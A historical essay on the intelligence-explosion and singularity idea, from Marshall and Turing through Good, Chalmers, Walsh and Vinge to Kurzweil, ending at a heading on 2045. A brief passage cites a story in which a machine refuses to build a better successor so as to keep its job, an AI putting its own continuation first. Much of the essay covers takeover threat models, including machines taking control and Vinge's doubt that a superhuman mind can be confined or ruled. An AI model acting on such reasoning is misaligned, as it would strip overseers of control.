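In about 1867, Alfred Marshall, who later became a famous economist, told a Cambridge debating society how machines might evolve without people breeding them. He described a machine whose brain was made of wheels connected by bands. Whenever two wheels moved at the same time, the band between them tightened, so the machine would learn to associate things that happened together. Marshall then supposed that the machine could make others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best at getting fuel would run longest, and the machines would evolve by natural selection. Few people heard of the idea because the talk wasn't published until 1994.

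Other writers in Taylor and Dorin's survey were more interested in what would happen to people. In 1879, George Eliot raised the prospect of mass unemployment. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and depend on a worldwide machine for everything, until the apparatus that repairs it breaks down. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them. They rebel, but they will die out because they don't have the secret formula for their living material.

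The physicist J. D. Bernal was more hopeful in 1929. He expected people to replace more and more of their bodies with artificial parts, and thought humanity might split into two species, one of which would reject technology. He also thought people would let artificial life evolve freely only in experiments.

Evolution is a weak reason to expect machines more intelligent than people. In Butler's version of the argument, selection favours whatever people find useful, and in Marshall's it favours whatever gets fuel. A machine can do either without being intelligent, and the screw, for example, has been useful for centuries.

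### Adams's law of acceleration

Adams measured progress by the use of power. In a chapter dated 1904, he estimated that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and proposed a general "law of acceleration". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he later extended this law to human thought and expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

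Coal alone could not have given him that date. Something that doubles every ten years grows 64-fold in 60 years, but it never reaches infinity, unlike some of the curves that scientists later fitted to population. In an essay of 1909, Adams used a different rule. He divided the history of thought into phases, and supposed that each phase lasted for the square root of the number of years in the phase before:

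- The mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900.
- The electric phase would last √300, or about 17½ years, until 1917.
- The "ethereal" phase would last √17½, or about four years, until 1921. Thought would then have reached the limit of its possibilities.

Adams allowed that the mechanical phase might last another hundred years, until 2000. The next two phases would then last 20 years (√400) and about four and a half years (√20), ending in about 2025.

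The rule gives different results depending on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60. The electric phase would then last 60 months, or five years, and would have ended in 1905, before Adams published the essay.

Unlike Butler, Adams made a forecast with a date that anyone could check. But he was writing about human thought and the power available to it, and the end date of his law did not depend on anyone building a machine that could think.

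### What Ulam remembered

The best-known remark about acceleration comes from Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam 1958). In a passage about his friend's wide interests, Ulam recalls a conversation they had about how technology kept speeding up and how people's lives were changing with it. He refers to "some essential singularity" past which human life in its familiar form "could not continue".

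That sentence is Ulam's whole account of the conversation. He didn't date it or say which of them had used the word "singularity". He also didn't put the words in quotation marks, although he had quoted von Neumann directly just before. In letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), Ulam described his first draft as "written in haste". The sentence already had its final wording in that draft, and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the institute where von Neumann had worked, replied that he would not change a word.

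In mathematics, a function grows towards infinity near some singularities, but near an "essential singularity" it behaves so wildly that it comes as close as you like to every possible value. Von Neumann and Ulam both knew the difference, so the phrase may have meant a point beyond which nobody could predict anything, rather than infinitely fast progress. However, one adjective in a remembered conversation is weak evidence for that reading. Ulam also reported that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, so the remark that human affairs "could not continue" might have meant a catastrophe.

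Some later writers have been less careful. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) credits von Neumann outright with the first use of "singularity" in connection with technology. Fisher and Severini treat the story as part of the singularity movement's "lore", which seems safer. As Vinge noted, von Neumann's remark seems to be about ordinary progress. It doesn't mention thinking machines.

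### Turing and machines that think

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued that machines would probably soon surpass us once they had started to think. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

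In another BBC talk that year, he considered whether people could control such machines by turning off the power at the right moments. Even if that worked, he thought, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He expected the danger to arrive within the next thousand years, if it arrived at all. This is compatible with his other talk, because here he was estimating when the first thinking machines would appear, while in the other he was discussing how quickly they would then overtake us.

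Turing expected machines to outgrow people because they could keep accumulating what they learned. When a mathematician dies, most of what she knows dies with her, and her students have to start from the beginning. A machine could keep learning for centuries, but Turing didn't suggest that it would build a better machine.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this belief had led people to dismiss Butler too easily.

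His evidence was a program that played draughts. It scored each possible move by giving numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces won or lost. From time to time it stopped playing and calculated from the record of past games which weights would have fitted the wins best. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. It still played the end of a game clumsily, because it used the same strategy throughout.

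Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous just by being faster than people, even if it was no more intelligent. A driver who understands his car perfectly well still hits the wall if he reacts too slowly. If people take longer to understand what a machine is doing than the machine takes to do it, their criticism comes too late. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In another example, a machine that had learned to fight from war games might win on points while destroying the country it was fighting for.

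Wiener compared the problem to slavery. Slave owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. He thought the takeover Butler had foreseen would come nearer as machines became more capable, but he didn't think it was close. He expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level "for a long time", although that level might keep rising.

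A machine at Wiener's lowest level follows a fixed policy. A machine at the next level improves its policy by learning, as the draughts program did when it changed its weights, but it could not change its list of factors or its method of learning. A machine one level higher might improve the method, and Wiener saw no definite limit to how many levels engineers could build. This comes close to recursive self-improvement, but he drew no conclusion about speed from it, and in his account the designers were still people.

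### Who came closest to Good's loop?

The missing step was for machines to design better successors instead of copying themselves. Taylor and Dorin found versions of this idea in science fiction from 1929 onwards.

| Story | What the machines design | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| S. Fowler Wright, *Automata* (1929) | Their own offspring, once they no longer need people to service them | The machines take over |
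| John W. Campbell, *The Last Evolution* (1932) | A super-intelligent machine to fight off alien invaders, which leads to further rounds of better machines | They die out because of the invasion |
| Campbell, *The Machine* (1935) | Better versions of a thinking machine, which a human-like race has told to improve itself | The race grows so dependent on the machine that it leaves for their own good |
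| Joseph E. Kelleam, *Rust* (1939) | More robots like themselves, but they fail and rust away | They are already extinct |
| Philip K. Dick, *Second Variety* (1953) | New and more human-like killer robots | One character wonders if a new species will replace them |

Campbell came closest. In *The Machine*, he described a machine that improves itself, and in *The Last Evolution* he also saw that this could happen quickly. The last two people alive console themselves that living things take thousands of years to advance one step, while a machine "overnight leaps ahead to new heights". But because he was writing stories, he didn't have to explain why each new machine would be a better designer than the last, or why the improvements wouldn't run out.

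Among scientists, von Neumann probably came closest to expecting machines to outgrow people, though not in the conversation that Ulam remembered. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he argued that machines below a certain complexity could only build machines simpler than themselves. Above that level, each machine might build others more complex and capable than itself, and the process could become explosive. He was thinking of how living things reproduce and evolve, and he didn't predict that such machines would outthink people. The lectures were not published until 1966, a year after Good's paper. Ulam wrote that von Neumann's illness and early death let him only begin his theory of such machines.

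## What was Good's intelligence explosion, and does the argument hold?

Good's intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in machine intelligence that he expected once machines could design better machines than humans can. People now often call the process behind it recursive self-improvement, whether a machine rebuilds itself or builds a replacement.

The idea was older than Good's 1965 paper. He referred readers to a book review he had published in 1951. In an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had already predicted an "explosion" after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

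Good's 1965 paper is more than 50 pages long, but the intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph and a few remarks. Most of the rest is a theory of how the brain remembers things and understands what words mean.

### Why Good wanted the machine early

Good gave few reasons for his opening claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He thought it would create social problems, but might solve them along with the ones microbes and people had already created. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, suggests that Good was thinking of the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. Good had spent the Second World War breaking German codes using some of the first electronic computers, and Barrat thinks he hoped a machine could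 save the world again.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anybody needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave out that condition. It is a strange safeguard, because a machine that wasn't docile would have no reason to give honest instructions, and people would struggle to check instructions from a mind far beyond their own. Good did not say how to make the machine docile.

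Three years earlier, Good (1962) proposed in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If the Americans and the Russians each built one, he thought the two machines would presumably hold a summit by satellite and decide to join together.

### What the machine would cost

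B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable, though he gave no calculation, that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

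An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He added that its value might be negative, for example because people could become redundant. He also wondered whether the machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle it when it became obsolete.

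Simulating every human neuron, at ten dollars each, would cost about $100 billion. Good doubted that anybody would provide more than £100 million, and feared that even this would be hard to raise "without first building the machine". In the meantime, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working closely together. He hoped that what they achieved by about 1980 would persuade donors to pay for the rest.

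Good thought the machine would probably be a vast artificial neural network, with an ordinary computer for routine calculation. He expected computers to work about a million times as fast as a neuron soon. But the brain does an enormous number of things at once, so he assumed the machine would have to be "ultraparallel" too. Wiring that many parts together would be difficult, so he suggested giving them tiny radio transmitters and receivers instead. Two artificial neurons would form a connection by tuning to the same frequency and strengthen it by tuning more accurately.

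People would then teach the machine much as they teach a child, with rewards and punishments. It would need to be good at ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good thought that what babies learn about objects and sounds before they can talk was more remarkable than anything they learn later. If so, building a machine with the intelligence of an ape would be most of the struggle.

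### Cell assemblies

Good needed a theory of the brain because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to resemble a brain. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons active together for about half a second. In Good's version, each assembly is spread across the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He guessed that the assembly for a word might use a thirtieth of the cortical neurons, so each neuron must belong to many assemblies.

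Good added smaller groups, which he called subassemblies, to explain how one thought leads to another:

1. An assembly becomes active and damps down the rest of the cortex, so that no other assembly can be very active at the same time.
2. It tires and breaks up, but some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds.
3. The surviving subassemblies, together with whatever the senses are picking up, determine which assembly becomes active next.
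4. Two thoughts are associated if their assemblies have many subassemblies in common.

Good's best illustration is the recitation of pi. Suppose the brain has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. The digit 5 occurs many times in pi and different digits follow it, so you can't work out the next digit from the last one alone. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the part you have learnt, the last six digits are always enough. For instance, 5 follows 415926. Each digit's subassemblies die out one after another, so those still active show which digits you have just said and how long ago you said them.

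Learning happens at the connections between neurons. Good supposed that a connection has a small chance of growing stronger each time it helps a neuron fire, and a small chance of weakening while it is idle. If every use strengthened a connection, all the connections would end up at full strength and the brain would be useless.

People connect "ferry" with "fare" even if they have never encountered the two words together, so frequent pairing can't be the only source of associations. Good explained this by saying that "ferry" is used in the same contexts as "bus". Some mechanism must group such words, perhaps by forming a new assembly for "vehicle", and he thought this might feel like a flash of inspiration.

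He also explained meaning in terms of efficiency. If each fact could be stated in a hundred ways, a brain that stored every wording separately would need 10,000 links to connect two facts, whereas a brain that stored only their meanings would need one.

Good called all this speculative, but the argument for an explosion doesn't depend on it, because the theory was only for building the first machine. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use. Neural networks were a good choice, since today's language models are neural networks that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections, but they don't use his assemblies.

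### Good's change of mind

In 1998, the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy years later from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for decades.

In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, written during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

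Good had not withdrawn the argument for an explosion and, if anything, took it more seriously, because he no longer relied on the machine being docile. The biography gives competition between countries as the reason, which is a different worry from the one about control in 1965. Even if somebody knew how to build a safe machine, a country afraid of losing the race might not wait for it.

### The argument in steps

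Good packed his argument into a few lines. The philosopher David Chalmers spelt it out in more detail. With the steps Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, added, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any that people can design.
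4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, the third and so on.
6. Machine intelligence will therefore explode, and human intelligence will be left far behind.

Step 3 is less secure than it looks, because Good's machine only has to beat any individual, while thousands of people will have spent decades designing it. As with Bostrom's 400 chip engineers, a machine might outdo each of them and still not replace the whole team. Extra copies or speed could make up the difference, but then the explosion depends on the available hardware as well as on intelligence.

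Steps 4 and 5 then follow if more intelligence always means more skill at design. But they show only that each machine can design a better one. Step 6 requires the improvements to be large and to come quickly, which doesn't follow from the first five steps.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers divided the argument into stages so that a critic would have to say which one fails. To AI (at least average human level) and AI+ (above every human) he added "AI++", a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

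- *Equivalence:* There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
- *Extension:* If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- *Amplification:* If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. He allowed "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

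For the equivalence premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. Penrose denies that any computer could simulate a conscious brain but thinks the brain works by physical processes, so Chalmers replied that engineers could build something that used the same processes. He set Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make the same point with chess programs, which pursue their goals well without being conscious.

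A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters such as nuclear war, lack of motivation, and deliberate prevention. Good had already considered a case of lack of motivation, from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

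Defeaters make the conclusion easier to defend, but they may make it too easy. If every obstacle counts as a defeater, the argument shows only that there will be an explosion unless something prevents it. Chalmers saw this and restricted the term to things that stop a system from using a capacity it already has. But he admitted in a note that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a lack of capacity. Suppose a brilliant machine can't build its successor because there aren't enough chips. Chalmers's premise is still true if we say that the machine has the capacity but is in unfavourable circumstances, and false if we say that it lacks the capacity. Under either description, anyone trying to predict whether there will be an explosion has to consider the supply of chips.

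### Does a gain in intelligence pay for the next one?

The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people can design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can design one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

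This is the weakest step in the argument. The table gives three invented cases in which people score 100 for intelligence and the first machine they build scores 110. The cases differ only in how much each later machine improves on the one before it.

| | Each gain is half the last | Each gain is the same size | Each gain is 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First machine | 110 | 110 | 110 |
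| Second machine | 115 | 120 | 121 |
| Third machine | 117.5 | 130 | 133 |
| Tenth machine | Almost 120 | 200 | 259 |
| Twenty-fifth machine | Almost 120 | 350 | 1,083 |

Every machine in the table designs a better one, so all three cases fit steps 1 to 5. Only the right-hand column looks like an explosion. In the left-hand column, the machines keep improving forever but never reach 120.

The time between machines matters too. If the first takes a year to build and each later one takes twice as long as its predecessor, the tenth will arrive after 1,023 years, even if every gain is 10 per cent. But machines that think faster might build their successors sooner. Chalmers called this a speed explosion and distinguished it from the intelligence explosion because either could happen without the other.

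Good's reasons for expecting large gains came mostly from biology. In 1962 he wrote that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one equal to a human baby for many times the cost. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would then produce a baby Newton or better. The engineers could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

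Newton's brain can't have needed much more material than anybody else's, but this doesn't show how much better a Newton would be at designing brains, which the argument depends on. Nobody has evidence about that, because no person has ever designed a mind as good as their own.

Good recognised that gains in machine intelligence might stop at a "ceiling". Machines would then be extremely useful for looking things up but would produce uninspired music and poetry, and the hope of an explosion in science would rest on specially bred human geniuses. He also noted that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, like an oversized company. He thought a ceiling unlikely but did not claim to have ruled one out.

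Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the intelligence explosion as a question about returns on investment. He asks how much more intelligent a system becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself, and calls this an open problem. His position is more modest than that of Good, who wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### Diminishing returns

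In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks the left-hand column is more realistic. He points out that AI researchers have often made quick progress at first and then found further improvement very difficult. He notes that if each generation improves by only half as much as the last, a system may improve itself an infinite number of times without ever exceeding twice its starting intelligence.

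Research on intelligence may also get harder as it advances. Walsh quotes Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who wrote with Mark Greaves about a "complexity brake", meaning that the more deeply scientists study a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need to make progress. Machines could then become much better researchers and still make slower progress, because the problems would be getting harder faster than the machines improved.

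The philosopher David Thorstad raises the same objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, and there are good figures to support it. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

The same figures can also support the case for an explosion. Chips went through about 20 doublings in that time, so each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more researchers than the last. Better chips don't increase the number of human researchers. But if programs running on those chips did the research, each doubling might let a company run about twice as many researchers for the same money, far more than the extra 15 per cent it would need. On these assumptions, diminishing returns would not prevent the explosion.

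But the assumptions are generous. Twice as many transistors don't always do twice as much useful work, and 200 copies of a researcher who is stuck may all be stuck on the same problem. Ideas may also run out faster in the search for better learning methods than they have for chips. Diminishing returns therefore make an explosion less certain without ruling it out. The outcome depends on how fast the problems get harder and how fast the supply of research grows.

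### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's other objection is that the slowest part of a process sets the speed of the whole. Besides thinking, AI research requires building data centres, manufacturing chips and waiting for experiments to finish.

Suppose a project takes ten months, five for thinking and five for running experiments. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast would cut the thinking to a few hours, but the project would still take just over five months. That is almost twice as fast, and any further increase in intelligence could cut only a few more hours of thinking.

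A better thinker might need fewer experiments. It could choose them more carefully, learn more from each one or find a design that needs less hardware. Good believed that ingenuity and hardware could replace each other to a surprising extent. He guessed that a well-designed machine of 10<sup>9</sup> components might do as well as a carelessly designed one of 10<sup>13</sup>. If that is roughly right, a superhuman designer could make its successor perform like a machine 10,000 times as large without adding parts.

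That would be an enormous gain, but a designer can make it only once. After the waste is gone, further progress needs more components, and those come from factories that take years to build. The bottleneck objection is therefore stronger against a prolonged explosion than against a sudden jump at the start, which might be large enough to leave people behind.

One of the editors of the book that contained Good's 1962 essay made a related point in a note at the end. The editor suggested that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make any progress.

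### Walsh's other objections

In 2016, Walsh thought superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, but that people might have to painfully program much of it themselves. He doubts that machines will improve at a runaway, exponential rate.

He thinks one of his strongest arguments is that people confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing tasks. A program that learns to recognise speech doesn't learn to improve its own learning method. People also find it much easier to get better at one thing than at learning in general. Scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the last century.

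This objection works well against anyone who thinks a learning program will naturally turn into a self-improving one, but not against Good, whose machine is by definition better than people at every intellectual activity, including inventing learning methods. A machine could also test changes on a copy of itself, which people can't do with their brains. The objection does show how much Good's definition assumes, because a machine that outdid us at nearly everything, but not at AI research, would not start an explosion.

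Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point. It is one point on a range that runs from cockroaches upwards, and he suspects people choose it out of vanity. A better reason for choosing it is that people currently design AI. Once machines can do the designers' jobs, the speed of progress no longer depends on how many human designers there are. Still, Walsh is right that matching human intelligence may not be enough. People may not be intelligent enough to build a machine that can set off an explosion, even if they can build one more intelligent than themselves. This is a problem for Chalmers, who assumes in his premises that each stage leads to the next.

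He objects to arguments from speed with a version of Vinge's dog example, in which a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Good and Chalmers can accept this, since neither argues that speed alone would produce intelligence.

Another objection is that the laws of physics restrict what any machine can do, and there may be other limits on intelligence that nobody has discovered. A further objection is that some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that better computers hardly help. If adding one more town to a delivery route doubles the work of finding the best route, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more towns in the same time.

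Chalmers agrees that physics would eventually stop the growth. But he doubts that human brains are near that limit, and an explosion that stopped far above us would still be an explosion from our point of view. As for the delivery route, Walsh himself says that AI usually finds good answers instead of perfect ones. People can't solve the hardest problems perfectly either, so a machine doesn't have to solve them perfectly to outdo us.

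Finally, Walsh points out that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, the values in the table's right-hand column would plot as a straight line. Because there is no agreed scale, it is safer to describe an explosion by what the machines could do, and how soon, than by a curve.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Walsh could write that deep learning had not improved itself and that humans had made every advance in its methods. Whether this is still true is disputed. Leighton Woodhouse, who made a video on the path to superintelligence for The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its AI could be advancing twice as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025. If so, he concludes, the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement.

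This figure is uncertain. "Could be" allows for a much smaller increase, and the estimate is a company's judgement of its own progress, passed on by a commentator. A company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips. Finding out how much of the increase comes from AI would require comparing similar research done with and without it.

A doubling of the pace of research would fit either side's view. In the bottleneck example, a machine that thought a thousand times as fast also doubled the pace, but could then raise it very little further. An explosion requires the faster research to produce AI that speeds up research again by a similar proportion. If the next systems raised the pace from 2 times the old rate to 4 and then 8, the pattern would look like the right-hand column, whereas a rise to 2.5 and then 2.75 would look like Walsh's.

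## What did Vinge and Kurzweil mean by the singularity?

Vinge used "the singularity" to mean the arrival of minds more intelligent than ours. Kurzweil used it to mean a period in which technology improves so fast that it permanently changes human life. Both expected it before 2050 and thought that people might merge with their machines, but they disagreed about how much anyone can predict. Vinge thought nobody could foresee what would happen afterwards, while Kurzweil thought people could work out in advance when the singularity would come.

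### A wall across science fiction

In a one-page column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a kind of singularity, "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his writings, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

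Vinge had come across the problem as a novelist. Early in his career he suggested to the magazine editor John W. Campbell, who had written *The Last Evolution*, a story about a person with superhuman intelligence. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can describe a faster spaceship without knowing how to build one, but it is much harder to invent the plans of a character far cleverer than the author.

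In the column, Vinge wrote that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. By 1993, he was describing "an opaque wall across the future". Writers had once placed the unknowable future millions of years away, but now even a story about people settling the planets seemed to lie beyond the wall.

### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

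The four routes in the 1993 paper were a single computer, a network together with its users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge was more confident because there were several routes, so one could succeed if another failed. But he noted that the first three all depend on better hardware, so they could easily fail together. He also based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware.

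Nobody knew how much hardware a mind needs. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Most thought computers would match it in 10 to 40 years. A few suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, and that computers might therefore be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every two years, it would take about 20 years to make up a factor of 1,000. Making up a factor of ten billion would take about 66 years, until about 2058, which is long after the end of Vinge's range.

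### Why he preferred to improve people

Vinge thought that intelligence amplification (using computers to extend human minds) was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than the AI projects most people imagined. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, whereas an AI researcher has to find out what a mind is and then build one from nothing.

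Vinge suggested some projects that computer scientists could start at once. Chess tournaments could admit teams of one human and one computer. Programs that advise managers could also take guidance from them. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

Direct connections to the brain would be harder. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second, roughly a dozen typed characters, would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would need to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. He wondered whether a brain might adapt better if the electrodes were in place as it grew, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

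Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer than building AI, but he admitted that he hadn't shown this. He worried that the first people to improve their minds might form a "rather sinister elite". Humans, in his view, evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human who kept those instincts. He also didn't think that people who enhanced themselves would stay much as they were. A mind would have to grow to avoid repeating itself after a few thousand years, he wrote, but if it grew without limit it might have little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been.

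### Why models fail

Vinge thought prediction would break down for two reasons. One was the gap in intelligence, which he compared to the gap between humans and animals. The other was speed. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tests each change in the real world over generations. People can imagine what would happen and reject a bad idea in seconds, and Vinge estimated that this lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines would run such simulations much faster still, so he expected a change as large as the one from animals to humans.

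Vinge said we would have to discard our "models", by which he meant the ones people use to think about the future. These models assume that humans are the most intelligent beings around. An economist who forecasts wages, for example, assumes that employers need people. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity because of this failure of models. He regretted that the word made people think of infinity, and said he had never claimed that anything would become infinite.

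### Could anyone stop it?

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Vinge used the same reasoning against attempts to control the machines. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines or giving them rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge doubted that people could confine a mind that thought a million times faster than they did. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the unrestricted machine.

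This explains why people would keep taking steps that benefit whoever takes them. It is a less convincing explanation for the last step, because Vinge also thought that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits". A government that believed this would have little to gain from building one first. But it might not recognize the last step, since Vinge expected the breakthrough to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting some settings. It might also expect a rival to go ahead anyway. In 1998 Vinge imagined two countries, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win for ever, taking bigger and bigger risks as the race reached its final hours. He thought that this might cause human extinction.

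Vinge thought people would have some influence over how the singularity happened. He compared them to someone about to start an avalanche, who can choose where to push but may not know which push is right.

### A world without a singularity

Vinge also considered what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware would start to improve more slowly in the early 2000s, because chips would become too complex to design and engineers would fail to automate the work. People would have very powerful computers and superb sound and pictures, but nothing would ever "wake up".

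Such a world might seem like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent predicted something like it in 1969, although he accepted that creating a greater-than-human intelligence would invalidate his forecast.

By 1998 Vinge thought software was the more likely obstacle. He proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the best possible performance of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to software performance, taking it from 6 to 9 on some scale, for example, and then from 9 to 12. Software would improve only linearly as hardware improved exponentially, and projects to build very large systems would keep ending in disaster.

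Vinge suggested watching how people build large software systems. If programmers kept specifying every step, he would bet on Murphy's Law rather than the singularity. If they turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology and began to describe their best systems as if they were animals, he would expect the singularity. Today's neural networks are closer to the second case, because people train them instead of writing them out rule by rule.

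He also listed signs that the singularity was approaching. Automation would replace people in increasingly high-level jobs until unemployment became lasting, and the most productive research groups would no longer be short of scientists.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil started from the kind of hardware trend Vinge relied on and made it part of a much more general law. The best-known such trend is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore's law describes an industry's record and is not a law of nature. It applies only to integrated circuits, whose components can't keep shrinking forever.

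In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that the end of Moore's law wouldn't matter much. He plotted the calculating speed per dollar of 49 machines, going back to about 1900. They used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar kept rising through every change of technology. By his figures, it doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

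His explanation has three steps:

1. A single technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it approaches its limits.
2. As it levels off, researchers have more reason to look for a replacement, which starts an S-curve of its own. When engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller, for example, transistors took over.
3. The curve that runs along the tops of all these S-curves, which mathematicians call the envelope, is exponential.

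Kurzweil gave two reasons for the third step. People use each generation of tools to make the next, and investors put more money into a technology as it becomes more useful.

S-curves don't have to combine in this way. Suppose each technology lasts ten years and raises the limit tenfold. The limits are 10, 100 and 1,000, and the envelope is exponential. If each new technology only adds 10 to the limit, the limits are 10, 20 and 30, and the envelope is a straight line. If each one multiplies the limit by ten but takes twice as long to arrive as the last, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Kurzweil's law therefore depends on the next technology arriving on time and being better by a large enough factor. That has happened in computing for a century, but not with passenger aircraft, which are no faster now than in the 1960s.

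Kurzweil applied the law to technology in general and said that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One can get this figure by counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Counting each decade at its starting rate gives half as much progress. That is still an enormous amount, but it isn't clear what a "year of progress" is or how anybody could check that the rate had doubled.

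### What happens in 2045

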